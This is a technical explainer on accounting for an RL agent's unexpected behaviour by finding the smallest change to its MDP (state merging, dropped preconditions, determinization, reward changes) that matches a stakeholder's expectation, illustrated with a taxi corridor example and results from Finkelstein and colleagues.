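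An action mapping $\psi$ merges actions just as $\phi$ merges states. It suits a stakeholder who doesn't distinguish between two actions. Finkelstein and colleagues define the mapping but don't specify what a merged action does, so the explainer has to decide. In the corridor, "pick up" and "drop off" could become one action, "handle passenger", which does whichever is possible. The taxi still goes left, so failing to distinguish these two actions doesn't explain the surprise.

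Merging too much makes the method useless. Suppose $\psi$ sends all five actions to a single action, $a_0$. Whatever the stakeholder expects in a state $s$, the mapping turns it into $a_0$. The agent has no other action to take in the new MDP, so for every state that the anticipated policy covers

$$\psi(\tilde\pi(s)) = a_0 = \pi'(\phi(s))$$

The satisfaction ratio is 1 for an expectation of "right", but it would also be 1 for "left" or "refuel". Every policy satisfies every other, so we can't infer anything from the match about what this stakeholder believed.

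State mappings can be just as uninformative. If the taxi is expected to refuel in cell 1, an explainer could map that state to "cell 0, empty tank", where the taxi does refuel. As long as the agent takes each expected action in at least one state, some mapping will make its behavior match the expected behavior perfectly.

As a safeguard, the explainer can fix the list of changes before looking at what the stakeholder expects, and limit each change to altering one feature or merging one pair of actions. The explainer can also test a change against the opposite expectation. Merging "left" and "right" would match both expectations, whereas ignoring fuel makes the taxi go right, so it fails if the stakeholder expected left.

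### A misread gauge

Suppose the taxi's owner knows the fuel rule but misread the gauge and thought the tank was full. The obvious change is to start the taxi with 6 units of fuel instead of 2. This alters only the starting state, $s_0$, and the optimal action in a given state doesn't depend on where the episode began. Neither the Bellman equation nor value iteration, the standard planning algorithm that Abel describes, uses a starting state. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle. The best action in "cell 1, fuel 2", the state the expectation is about, is therefore still to go left.

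Retraining can hide this. A taxi that always starts with a full tank drives right and may rarely be in cell 1 with 2 units of fuel, so a neural network's action there would be a guess based on other states. If the guess happened to be "right", the explainer would record a meaningless success.

The owner's mistake is about which state the taxi is in, so it belongs in the state mapping. The explainer can leave the rules as they are and map each state to the one the owner thought they saw. If the owner believed there were 4 more units than there were, then for a taxi in cell $c$ with fuel $f$ and the passenger in situation $p$,

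$$\phi(c, f, p) = (c, \min(f+4,\, 6), p)$$

The three states on the direct route become "cell 1, fuel 6", "cell 2, fuel 5" and "cell 3, fuel 4". The agent's best actions in these states are right, right and pick up, so the satisfaction ratio is 1. This goes slightly beyond the scheme of Finkelstein and colleagues, in which $\phi$ changes nothing if the transform does not change the states.

The explainer can test smaller errors in the same way. Misreading 2 units as 3 would not explain the expectation, since a taxi with 3 units also goes left first. The owner must have believed there were at least 4, and the explainer can ask whether they did.

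"Cell 1, fuel 4" is a counterfactual state, meaning one that differs from the actual state and in which the agent would have taken the expected action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) presents a method that shows users how the environment should have looked for the agent to take another path. The paper argues that people who can't change the policy can still act on this by changing the environment. The taxi's owner, for example, could fill the tank the night before.

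### Actions with uncertain outcomes

If an action can turn out in several ways, the stakeholder may have considered only one of them. Determinization, a technique from planning research, removes this uncertainty by replacing the action with one or more predictable ones.

Single-outcome determinization keeps one result of each action and discards the rest. If it keeps the likeliest result $s^*$, then

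$$P'(s^* \mid s, a) = 1, \qquad s^* = \arg\max_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

All-outcomes determinization instead creates a separate action for each possible result, which allows the agent to choose the result it wants.

The difference shows in a version of the corridor task where the taxi has unlimited fuel and there is ice between cells 1 and 2. When the taxi drives right from cell 1, it crosses the ice with probability 0.8. Otherwise it slides into a ditch and stays there until the episode ends, for a return of −20. A dry side road also leads to cell 2 but takes four more actions. Trying to cross the ice has an expected return of 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 20 = 7.2, and the side road returns 10, so the taxi takes the side road, which surprises a stakeholder who expected it to drive straight on.

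Both transforms make "right" optimal here, with a return of 14. They would give different results if the ice held only 30 per cent of the time. The most likely result of going right would then be the ditch, so single-outcome determinization would still send the taxi down the side road. With all outcomes available, the taxi would choose "right without sliding". A stakeholder who expected "right" on such bad ice might know that a slide is possible but assume that a skilled driver can avoid it. When the ice is good, the explainer can't distinguish this stakeholder from one who has never thought about sliding.

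*FF-Replan*, by Yoon, Fern and Givan, describes a planner that has used both methods. It plans for the predictable version of a problem, follows that plan until something unexpected happens, and then plans again. The version that kept only the most likely outcomes won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition. Both versions failed most of the time on problems from that competition in which a bad outcome could make the goal unreachable. The version that kept only the most likely outcomes left the dead ends out of its model, and the other planned as if it could choose which outcome occurred. These faults make the transforms good models of people who underrate risk.

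All-outcomes determinization replaces one original action with several, so $\psi$ can no longer map "right" to a single action. Yoon and colleagues store a link from each new action back to the original, and an explainer can use such links to count any version of "right" as agreement.

The number of actions can also grow quickly. An action with five independent effects, each of which may or may not happen, has 32 possible results. In *A Polynomial All Outcome Determinization for Probabilistic Planning*, Keller and Eyerich avoid this growth by splitting an action into a series of smaller ones. On a route-finding problem with 98 original actions, their method produced 1,122 predictable actions, compared with 6,008 for the usual method. The drawback for an explainer is that the action the stakeholder expected becomes a sequence of steps they would not recognise.

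### Preconditions and effects

Dropping a precondition is the most direct way to model someone who doesn't know a rule. If $\text{pre}(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ requires, the transform removes a fact $p$:

$$\text{pre}'(a) = \text{pre}(a) \setminus \{p\}$$

When moving no longer requires fuel, the corridor taxi goes right, as the stakeholder expected.

The explainer has to decide how large a single change should be. In their student abstract, Finkelstein and colleagues used transforms that each modify one action. In the supplement to the main paper, they note that the number of transforms is a meaningful measure of distance only if each one changes a single element. In the corridor, though, "left" and "right" are separate actions with separate fuel requirements. Removing the requirement from "right" is enough to send the taxi to the passenger, and it counts as a smaller change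 than removing it from both. But people are unlikely to believe that a car needs fuel only to go left. It is better to treat "moving needs fuel" as one element, because people learn or miss the rule as a whole.

A stakeholder may also know that the taxi needs fuel but not realise how fast it burns it. The transform for this is delete relaxation, which ignores the facts that an action makes false. The next state keeps every fact in $s$ and gains the added ones:

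$$s' = s \cup \text{add}$$

Hoffmann and Nebel used this relaxation in *The FF Planning System* to estimate how far a planner is from its goal. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) extends the relaxation to numbers, such as a fuel level, by ignoring decreases.

*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes a planning benchmark, Mystery, that closely resembles the taxi example. Each move uses up a unit of fuel at the place where it starts. A real plan may need a detour through places with plenty of fuel, but a relaxed plan can always take the shortest route because it never uses up any fuel. A person who forgets that driving uses up fuel makes the same error. Coles, Coles and colleagues (2014) criticise the relaxation in *A Hybrid LP–RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* because it lets a planner spend the same money or materials repeatedly.

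The explainer should apply the relaxation only to the fuel. Moving also takes the taxi out of its old cell. If the explainer ignores that effect too, the taxi is in several cells at once, and a match would depend on something no stakeholder believes.

With 2 units of fuel in the tank, the taxi goes right and gets a return of 14 whether the change is to ignore the use of fuel or to drop the fuel requirement. With an empty tank, the taxi still drives if the requirement is dropped, but it stays where it is if moving requires fuel without using it up. Asking the stakeholder what the taxi would do with an empty tank could therefore show which mistake they made.

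The same difference affects the satisfaction ratio. The three-state expectation for the direct route includes cell 3 with an empty tank. Dropping the requirement makes "pick up" the best action there, so the ratio is 1. Under delete relaxation, the taxi is stranded in that state and all its actions tie, so only a ratio of 2/3 is guaranteed. The taxi would never reach that state if its fuel stayed at 2, so the lower ratio results from how the explainer recorded the expectation and is not evidence against the delete-relaxation explanation.

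Other stakeholders believe in a rule that doesn't exist, so the explainer adds that rule to the model as a precondition. Suppose the taxi starts with 4 units of fuel, which is just enough, and drives straight to the passenger, arriving with 2. Its owner expected it to refuel because they thought company policy forbids picking anyone up with fewer than 3. If "pick up" requires at least 3 units, the taxi has to visit the station first. Its best return falls from 14 to 11, and its best first action becomes left, as the owner expected.

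Rules that the stakeholder wrongly believes in are harder to find than rules they don't know about, because the explainer can only drop preconditions that the model contains but can add any fact as a precondition of any action. With 20 true-or-false features and 5 actions, there are up to 200 possible additions, since each action could require each feature to be true or to be false. Finkelstein and colleagues mention adding preconditions, but it was not one of the five types of transform in their experiments. Asking the stakeholder which rules they think apply may be quicker than trying every addition.

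### Rewards and the discount factor

A stakeholder can understand how the task works and still be wrong about what the agent is trying to achieve. Changes to $R$ or $\gamma$ fit the definition of a transform, but Finkelstein and colleagues give no formulas for them and do not test them.

In the corridor, several plausible changes fail. Raising the payment for a delivery makes the trip to the station more worthwhile. Lowering $\gamma$, to model a stakeholder who thinks the taxi is short-sighted, also fails, because for any $\gamma$ above 0, only going left leads to a delivery and an end to the costs.

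Suppose, however, that the stakeholder thinks the passenger pays the 20 on boarding. With $\gamma = 1$, going left is still best and returns 11, while going right and getting stranded with the passenger returns 0. If $\gamma$ is also 0.9, going right returns about 7.4 and going left about 5.7, because the taxi gets paid three steps sooner by going right. Neither change is enough alone, so a search that tries only single changes would miss this explanation.

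The explainer should be as selective about changes to rewards as about mappings. A bonus of 100 for driving right from cell 1 with exactly 2 units of fuel would make the taxi do so, for a return of 80 instead of 11. Bonuses tied this closely to the expectation could produce almost any behaviour. The explainer should change only the amounts or events that the stakeholder could plausibly be wrong about, such as when the passenger pays.

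### Several agents

When several agents share a task, a stakeholder may overlook how they obstruct one another. Finkelstein and colleagues give the example of taxis that can't occupy the same cell. An observer who doesn't know this may wonder why a taxi is waiting or taking a longer route. The transform drops the precondition that a cell must be empty before a taxi can enter it, which allows collisions. Other transforms could give the agents more ways to communicate or remove a limit on a shared resource, such as a station having only one pump.

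A match is harder to interpret with several agents than with one. Finkelstein and colleagues treat the agents as a cooperating group, and retraining the group can change how all of them behave. Once taxis can share cells, the taxi that surprised the observer might drive straight ahead because it can now pass through the other taxi, or because the other taxi has changed its route and cleared the road. Retraining only the surprising taxi while the other keeps its old policy would distinguish these possibilities.

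### Matching transforms to misunderstandings

| What the stakeholder may have wrong | Transform to try | Example from the taxi tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a feature | Merge states that differ only in that feature | Merge all fuel levels |
| Doesn't distinguish between two actions | Merge those actions | Join "pick up" and "drop off" |
| Misreads the current situation | Keep the rules and change the state mapping | Map 2 units of fuel to 6 |
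| Assumes an action always has its usual result | Keep only the likeliest outcome | The ice always holds |
| Assumes the agent can avoid bad luck | Make each outcome a separate action | The taxi chooses not to slide |
| Doesn't know a requirement | Drop a precondition | Moving needs no fuel |
| Doesn't realise that an action uses something up | Ignore that negative effect | Moving leaves the fuel level unchanged |
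| Believes in a rule that doesn't exist | Add a precondition | Picking up requires 3 units |
| Is wrong about what earns reward | Change the reward for a named event | The passenger pays on boarding |
| Is wrong about how much the agent values later rewards | Change the discount factor | Lower $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.9 |
| Overlooks conflicts between agents | Drop a shared constraint | Two taxis can occupy one cell |

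## Searching for the smallest change that accounts for the gap

An explainer may have dozens of possible changes to try without knowing in advance which change or combination will make the agent act as expected. Finkelstein and colleagues treat this as a search problem. Their program tries changed versions of the task in order of distance from the original and stops at the first one in which the agent behaves as the stakeholder expected.

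### The search step by step

The method follows Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network. Each node of this network is a version of the MDP, and each link applies one more transform. The length of a link is the distance between the two versions it joins. The search runs as follows:

1. Put the original MDP on a waiting list, at distance 0.
2. Take the version with the smallest distance off the list.
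3. Train the agent in that version and compare its policy with the anticipated policy. If they agree, stop and return the transforms that led there.
4. Otherwise, apply each transform to this version in turn. Add the results to the list, each at its parent's distance plus the length of the new link.
5. Go back to step 2, until a version works or the list is empty.

If every transform has length 1, the search tries all the single changes, then all the pairs, and so on.

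In the corridor, the stakeholder expects "right" in the starting state. Suppose the explainer's list contains three preconditions to drop, and the search takes them in this order:

| Change | Distance | Best return | Best first action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | Left | Reject |
| Pick up the passenger from any cell | 1 | 11 | Left or pick up | Reject |
| Drop off without the passenger aboard | 1 | 12 | Left | Reject |
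| Move without fuel | 1 | 14 | Right | Accept |

Picking the passenger up from a distance still takes one action, so the return stays at 11. If the taxi can complete a delivery without her, it skips the pick-up and earns 12. In both cases it has to drive four cells to her destination with fuel for two, so it goes to the station first. The taxi takes the direct route only when moving needs no fuel.

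The search ends there without trying any pairs. The three single changes were at the same distance, so their order was arbitrary. Because the search stops at its first success, it doesn't show whether another single change would also have worked.

### When the answer is the smallest change

Finkelstein and colleagues state two conditions under which the search returns the smallest change that works. The distance must be additive, which means that the lengths of the links add up to the distance from the original:

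$$d\bigl(M, T_2(T_1(M))\bigr) = d\bigl(M, T_1(M)\bigr) + d\bigl(T_1(M), T_2(T_1(M))\bigr)$$

The distance measure must also be monotonic, which means that a further transform never brings the task closer to the original. This matters because the search tries the closest versions first. When it reaches a version at distance $D$, everything still on the list is at least $D$ away, and further transforms can't bring them any closer. The search has therefore already tried every version closer than $D$.

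The guarantee fails if transforms can partly undo each other. Suppose one transform enlarges the fuel tank by 3 units and another shrinks it by 2. Together they change the tank by only 1 unit, but the search adds the sizes of the two changes and records a distance of 5. If some unrelated change at distance 4 also works, the search will accept it first.

Even when both conditions hold, the answer is the smallest change only among the transforms on the list. It also depends on the policy that training produced at each node, which can vary from run to run.

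### The cost of retraining

Dijkstra's algorithm is fast on a road map because looking up the length of a road takes almost no time. Here, every node needs a newly trained agent. With 20 transforms, each used at most once and at most three together, the number of ordered sequences is

$$20 + 20 \cdot 19 + 20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18 = 7{,}240$$

Often the order makes no difference. Dropping the fuel rule and then removing a wall gives the same task as doing it the other way round. The search can then keep a record of the combinations it has tried and skip the repeats, which leaves

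$$20 + 190 + 1{,}140 = 1{,}350$$

If training takes ten minutes, 1,350 runs take a little over nine days on one machine, and 7,240 take about 50. Without a limit on depth, there would be more than a million combinations. The search is fastest when one change is enough, which takes at most 20 runs, or three hours and 20 minutes. It is slowest when nothing on the list explains the surprise, because the explainer must then try every combination.

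Finkelstein and colleagues suggest three ways to save time.

### Reusing the old policy and updating near the change

The explainer can start training from the policy the agent learned before the change, rather than from scratch. The corridor taxi's policy already covers picking up and delivering a passenger, so training only has to change the first move.

But an agent that follows its old policy may never be affected by the change. On its usual trip, the taxi goes left, refuels and completes the delivery with one unit of fuel remaining. Its tank is never empty, so the trip stays the same when the explainer drops the fuel rule. A taxi that has largely stopped exploring would keep driving left, and the explainer would reject the right answer.

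Focused updating addresses this by having the agent collect experience first in the states that the change affects directly, and then in the states that lead to them. When a wall disappears, for example, training starts in the cells next to it. In the corridor, it would start with the tank empty. The value of being in cell 3 with no fuel and the passenger waiting rises from −18 to 16. That raises the value of cell 2 with one unit of fuel from −19 to 15, and the value of going right from the starting state from −20 to 14, which is better than going left. The explainer must be able to place the agent in states of its choice, which is usually easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

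### Testing changes in groups

The third shortcut tests many changes at once. If letting the taxi drive through every wall makes no difference to its behaviour, the explainer doesn't test each wall separately. With twelve walls, one training run replaces twelve. If it does make a difference, the explainer has done one extra run.

The idea comes from research on redesigning environments to help the agents in them. *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) describes a cleaning robot in a furnished room, where a designer must choose a few pieces of furniture to remove. To estimate the benefit of removing one piece, the program calculates how well the robot would do if every piece in that part of the room were gone, then reuses the result for the other pieces nearby. With up to three changes allowed, on the problems that all the methods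 solved, an exhaustive search took about 230 seconds on average, while the search with grouped estimates took about 6.

Keren and colleagues proved that grouping is safe for their purpose if the order of the changes doesn't matter and no change can make the agent worse off. In that case, removing all the furniture is at least as good for the robot as removing one chair. They warn that the proof doesn't cover problems where the aim is to make an agent adopt a particular policy. An explainer has that kind of aim, and grouping can hide the answer even when both conditions hold.

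Suppose a taxi can reach its passenger by a north road of six moves or a south road of eight. Each move costs 1, and both roads have a toll of 5. The taxi goes north. The stakeholder knows about the north toll but not the south one, and so expects the taxi to go south.

| Tolls dropped | Cost of north road | Cost of south road | Taxi's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 13 | North |
| North only | 6 | 13 | North |
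| South only | 11 | 8 | South |
| Both | 6 | 8 | North |

Dropping the south toll gives the expected behaviour. But if the explainer tests the tolls as a group, the changes offset each other and the taxi still goes north. The explainer would then rule out both tolls without testing either alone.

Comparing costs would have avoided this mistake, because dropping both tolls cuts the taxi's cost from 11 to 6. When the changes only remove costs or restrictions, comparing costs is a safer test. If removing a whole group of them doesn't improve the agent's best return from the starting state, removing one member can't either, and the old route remains optimal.

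The explainer should also discard a group only at the node where it tested that group. In the corridor, moving the passenger's payment forward to boarding changes the taxi's first move only if $\gamma$ is also lowered. A search that permanently discarded the payment change at the start would never find this combination.

### What counts as a small change

In their experiments, Finkelstein and colleagues measured distance by counting changes. Their supplement lists several alternatives from research on transfer learning, where a measure of similarity helps predict whether a policy learned in one task will be useful in another. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) divides these measures into those that compare models and those that compare performance.

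*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) proposes two measures of the first kind. Finkelstein and colleagues describe this approach as adding up the distances between each state in one MDP and its counterpart in the other. Wang, Dong and Shao represent an MDP as a network of states and actions, and treat two states as similar if their neighbours are similar.

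Several of these methods build on the bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. For states $s$ and $t$, it is the smallest distance that satisfies

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,\bigl|R(s,a) - R(t,a)\bigr| + \gamma\, K_d\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $K_d$, the Kantorovich distance, is the least total distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines the distance between two MDPs as the distance between their starting states. If nothing in the task is random, there is a simpler way to read the formula. Imagine carrying out the same sequence of actions in both MDPs and adding up the discounted differences in reward. The metric is $1-\gamma$ times the largest total that any sequence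 can produce.

These measures can differ from a person's sense of what is small. The next table compares three changes to the corridor with $\gamma$ set to 0.9. One is a bonus of 11.3 for driving right from the starting state, just enough to make the taxi do so.

| Change | Number of changes | State–action pairs affected | Bisimulation distance | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move without fuel | 1 | 20 | 1.59 | Right |
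| Drop off without the passenger aboard | 1 | 7 | 1.27 | Left |
| Bonus for "right" in the starting state | 1 | 1 | 1.13 | Right |

The count of state–action pairs leaves out the number of steps taken. By either of the finer measures, the bonus is the smallest change and the fuel rule the largest. The fuel rule affects many states because it is general, which also makes it useful to someone trying to understand the taxi. Although nobody had the bonus in mind, a search that minimised the bisimulation distance would select it over the fuel rule.

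If we only count changes, the bonus and the fuel rule rank equally, so the explainer still has to leave such bonuses off the list. For this purpose, the list probably matters more than the metric.

The finer measures also pose a technical problem for the search, which needs the distance from one MDP to another through a third to equal the direct distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* that their generalised bisimulation metric obeys the triangle inequality, so the indirect distance is never shorter than the direct one, but it can be longer. An explainer who wants to use such a metric could let the search collect every combination that works up to the depth limit, then measure each one's distance from the original directly.

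### Calculating the least change to the rewards

If the explainer changes only the rewards, knows the transition probabilities and has an expected action for every state, a linear programme gives the smallest change without a search. A linear programme minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves large programmes quickly.

The constraints come from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and looks for rewards that would make it optimal. Let $\pi$ be the expected policy and $\Delta(s,a)$ the change to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. Write $R_\pi$ and $\Delta_\pi$ for the lists of rewards and changes for the actions that $\pi$ takes, and $P_\pi$ for the table of transition probabilities under $\pi$. The values of the states under $\pi$ then satisfy

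$$V = R_\pi + \Delta_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V$$

which rearranges to

$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(R_\pi + \Delta_\pi)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy and the transition probabilities are fixed, so $V$ is a weighted sum of the unknown changes plus a constant. The policy is optimal if no other action does better in any state. To rule out ties, we can require it to win by a small margin $\varepsilon$. The whole problem is then

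$$\min_\Delta \sum_{s,a} |\Delta(s,a)|$$

subject to, for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than $\pi(s)$,

$$V(s) \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \varepsilon$$

Writing each change as an increase minus a decrease, both at least zero, removes the absolute values, which aren't linear. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n(k-1)$ constraints. The agent doesn't have to retrain.

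When rewards depend only on the state, the constraints reduce to a condition that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used to describe all the rewards that fit a given policy:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every policy is then optimal. The margin excludes that reward. They also show that, when the transition probabilities are estimated, the number of samples needed for their own version of the problem grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and has no limit when the policy can only tie with other policies.

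*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) uses a similar programme to find payments that would lead an agent to follow a chosen policy. For example, a website might reward users for contributing content. The programme minimises the expected total payment instead of the sum of the changes, and doesn't allow punishments. If the agent's own rewards are unknown, the party offering the payments guesses them, offers payments that would work if the guess were right, and observes what the agent does. If the agent doesn't follow the chosen policy, its response rules out that guess and others like it, and the party tries again with a new guess. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which this takes few rounds.

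A change that works as an incentive may be useless as an explanation. In the corridor with $\gamma$ back at 1, suppose the stakeholder expects "right" in the starting state and the taxi's usual actions everywhere else. (The inverse still exists, because every episode ends.) Going left returns 11 and going right returns −20. The taxi can collect any one bonus at most once, so the changes must add up to at least 31, apart from the small margins that break ties. Adding the whole amount to the reward for "right" in the starting state satisfies every constraint. But the stakeholder learns only that the taxi would have gone right for an extra reward of 31, not why it went left.

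The programme tends to produce answers like this because minimising a sum of absolute values favours solutions that change a few rewards and leave the rest alone. Zhang and Parkes note that if rewards can depend on both the state and the action, every policy is strictly best under some reward function. The programme then always has a solution, whatever policy the stakeholder expected, so finding one is not evidence of what they believed.

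Restricting the changes to named events makes the result more informative, because the programme can then fail. If only the payment for a delivery may vary, no amount makes "right" the best first move in the corridor. If the payment is above −11, the taxi goes left to refuel and then delivers. If it is below −11, the taxi does better not to deliver, and every first move returns −20. The explainer can conclude that a mistake about the payment alone does not account for the expectation.

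This approach also requires a complete policy, but stakeholders usually have expectations about only a few states. The explainer could fill in the rest with the agent's current actions, as in the corridor, but this adds conditions that the stakeholder never stated. If the explainer leaves those states open, the agent's choices there can change with the rewards, and $V$ is no longer a simple weighted sum. Problems with looser goals can be much harder. Zhang and Parkes report that it is NP-hard to find the payments that lead an agent to whichever policy is most valuable to someone else, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

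### The experiments

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the search in 12 environments. Ten had a single agent, including Taxi, Sokoban, Towers of Hanoi and Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice. Of the other two, one had several taxis sharing a grid and the other had two agents solving a Sokoban puzzle together. The single agents learned with Q-learning, SARSA, DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network) or CEM, which repeatedly samples policies and moves towards the best ones. The groups of agents used PPO, which adjusts a policy in small steps. Each agent trained for 600,000 to a million episodes of at most 60 steps.

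The explainer could merge states, drop preconditions, ignore negative effects, keep only an action's most likely outcome, or let the agent choose among outcomes. Each of these transforms changed one action or one feature, and the search combined at most three of them. In three environments, including the taxi, the rules weren't available in a readable form, so the explainer had to learn the transition probabilities before it could drop preconditions.

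The researchers compared three searches: an exhaustive one, one that reused old policies and focused its updates, and one that did both and also tested groups. With DQN agents, the exhaustive search matched the expectations best but was slow. In Triangle Tireworld, a driving task with flat tyres, it took more than seven times as long as the search with groups. The search with groups was the fastest in every environment, and its lowest satisfaction ratio was 84 per cent. With several agents it was again the fastest, but its satisfaction ratio was up to 10 per cent lower. These percentages are hard to interpret exactly because the paper defines the satisfaction ratio in two ways.

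The earlier student abstract gives exact figures for slightly different versions of the methods in three environments. Its version of policy reuse also skipped transforms that didn't directly affect the anticipated policy. Apple Picking is a variation on the taxi task in which running into a thorny wall can end the episode. Each cell below gives the share of cases solved and the average time in hours.

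| Environment and learner | Exhaustive | Reusing policies | Testing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, DQN | 99%, 5.5 | 95%, 3 | 98%, 1 |
| Taxi, SARSA | 100%, 5 | 97%, 2.5 | 98%, 1 |
| Taxi, CEM | 95%, 3 | 93%, 2.5 | 91%, 0.75 |
| Frozen Lake, DQN | 100%, 2 | 0%, 2 | 79%, 0.5 |
| Frozen Lake, SARSA | 85%, 3 | 0%, 3 | 81%, 0.5 |
| Frozen Lake, CEM | 50%, 0.5 | 50%, 0.5 | 74%, 0.25 |
| Apple Picking, DQN | 98%, 6 | 94%, 4 | 93%, 1.5 |
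| Apple Picking, SARSA | 99%, 6.5 | 96%, 4 | 93%, 1.5 |
| Apple Picking, CEM | 92%, 4 | 88%, 3 | 78%, 1 |

The abstract describes the loss from the shortcuts as negligible, which is fair for the taxi, but on Frozen Lake reusing policies solved no cases with two of the three learners. The abstract doesn't explain why. The agents may have kept their previously learned behavior, or the search may have skipped the transforms it needed. The times in those two rows are also puzzling, because they are supposed to be averages over the cases that all three methods solved, and there were no such cases.

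The result for Frozen Lake with CEM is odd in another way. An exhaustive search tries everything that a search with shortcuts tries, so it should never solve fewer cases, yet here it solved 50 per cent, while the search with shortcuts solved 74 per cent. Either the exhaustive search ran out of time or the same change produced different policies in different training runs. Either way, a failed search on a task like this is weak evidence that no explanation exists.

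A larger limitation is that the stakeholders were simulated: a planner worked out what someone unaware of certain features would expect. Dropping a precondition or merging states is a natural way to undo this kind of ignorance. In the early version, the planner also replaced random events with predictable ones, as some of the explainer's transforms do. The list was therefore likely to contain a suitable answer from the start. People can be surprised for reasons that aren't on any such list, and the experiments don't show how often that happens or how well the search handles it.

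The published results also cover only how well the agent's new behaviour matched the expectation and how long the search took. They don't include how often the search found the feature the researchers had hidden, although this would have been easy to check in the simulation.

The code and data are public, along with an example notebook, but no published study appears to have reused them or tried the search on expectations from real people.

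## Explaining agents whose model cannot be read

Changing a precondition or merging states requires a description of the task with named features and rules. Often only a simulator is available, which returns the next state for any state and action but doesn't list the rules. Some agents instead have a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what an action will do. In either case, the explainer can try an action in many states and work out one rule from the results. It can also keep the rules unchanged and look for a different state in which the agent would have acted as expected.

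### Recovering one missing precondition

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan and colleagues recover only the part of a symbolic model needed to answer a particular question. The stakeholder proposes a foil, here a full sequence of actions, and the explainer runs it in the simulator. If an action fails, the explainer looks for the missing precondition. If the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the explainer looks for the cause of the extra cost. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent could adopt it.

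The agent doesn't need to retrain, because the explainer only has to show why the foil does badly in the real task. Finkelstein and colleagues say their own search generalises this method to random environments, learning agents and changes other than missing preconditions.

The explanation uses concepts that the stakeholder supplies. Each concept is a statement that is true or false in a state, such as "there is fuel in the tank". A classifier, trained on examples of both cases, detects the concept in the simulator's raw states, which may be images or the contents of a game's memory. The explainer then works by elimination:

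1. List every concept that is false in the state where the action failed.
2. Collect other states by taking random walks from states in the plan and the foil.
3. Whenever the action works in one of these states, cross off the concepts that are false there, since the action didn't need them.
4. Stop when the sampling budget runs out. Any concept still on the list may be the missing precondition.

In the corridor, the foil is the direct trip: right, right, pick up, right, right, drop off. After three actions, the taxi is in cell 3 with the passenger aboard and an empty tank, so the fourth action fails. Suppose the vocabulary has three concepts that are false in that state: "there is fuel in the tank", "the taxi is at the station" and "the passenger is waiting".

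| Sampled state | Does "right" work? | Fuel in tank | At station | Passenger waiting | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, fuel 2, waiting | Yes | True | False | True | Fuel, waiting |
| Cell 2, fuel 0, waiting | No | False | False | True | Fuel, waiting |
| Cell 3, fuel 3, aboard | Yes | True | False | False | Fuel |

The failed attempt doesn't rule anything out, because an action can fail for any reason. The last state comes from the agent's own plan, after it has refuelled and picked up the passenger. If the explainer had tried only the states on the foil, "right" would have worked twice, both times with the passenger waiting. The explainer might then have told the owner that the taxi can't drive with a passenger aboard.

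### When the vocabulary is too small

The corridor's stakeholder has never heard of the fuel rule, so they may not think of fuel as a concept. With only the other two concepts, the samples in the table leave the list empty. Sreedharan and colleagues treat an empty list as a sign that the vocabulary is missing a necessary concept.

The explainer can then ask for more concepts, though many may be irrelevant. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using a saliency map as a hint. If the map highlights the gauge, the stakeholder can name what the gauge shows, and the explainer can run the elimination again with the new concept. They also suggest building a shared list of concepts for each type of task, so no single user has to supply them all.

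The signal isn't fully reliable. If the sample is too narrow, an irrelevant concept can survive by chance, and the explainer won't detect that anything is missing. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) describes a similar danger for systems that interpret people's input, which may rely on familiar concepts when the correct interpretation requires a new one. False alarms also happened in tests on a video game, where some classifiers missed a concept that was present, and the plain version of the elimination ruled out the correct answer.

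A list can also end up empty because the rule has alternatives. If a car could move on either petrol or battery power, it would sometimes move without petrol and sometimes without charge, so the elimination would discard both. The explainer can avoid this by adding "petrol or charge" as a compound concept. This needs no extra work from the stakeholder, because the program can combine the existing classifiers. But the list grows quickly, since ten concepts and their negations already give 180 useful "either-or" pairs.

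### How sure the explainer can be

A concept that survives the elimination may just be very common. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that it really is a precondition. Let $q$ be the probability before a sample, and $p$ the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. If the action works in a state where the concept is true, the new probability is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,p}$$

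Each such sample multiplies the odds by $1/p$. Suppose the explainer starts with $q = 0.5$. If the taxi has fuel in 80 per cent of states, one success raises the probability to 0.56 and ten raise it to 0.90. If the taxi had fuel in only 20 per cent of states, one success would raise it to 0.83, because a concept that rare would seldom be present by chance when the action succeeded.

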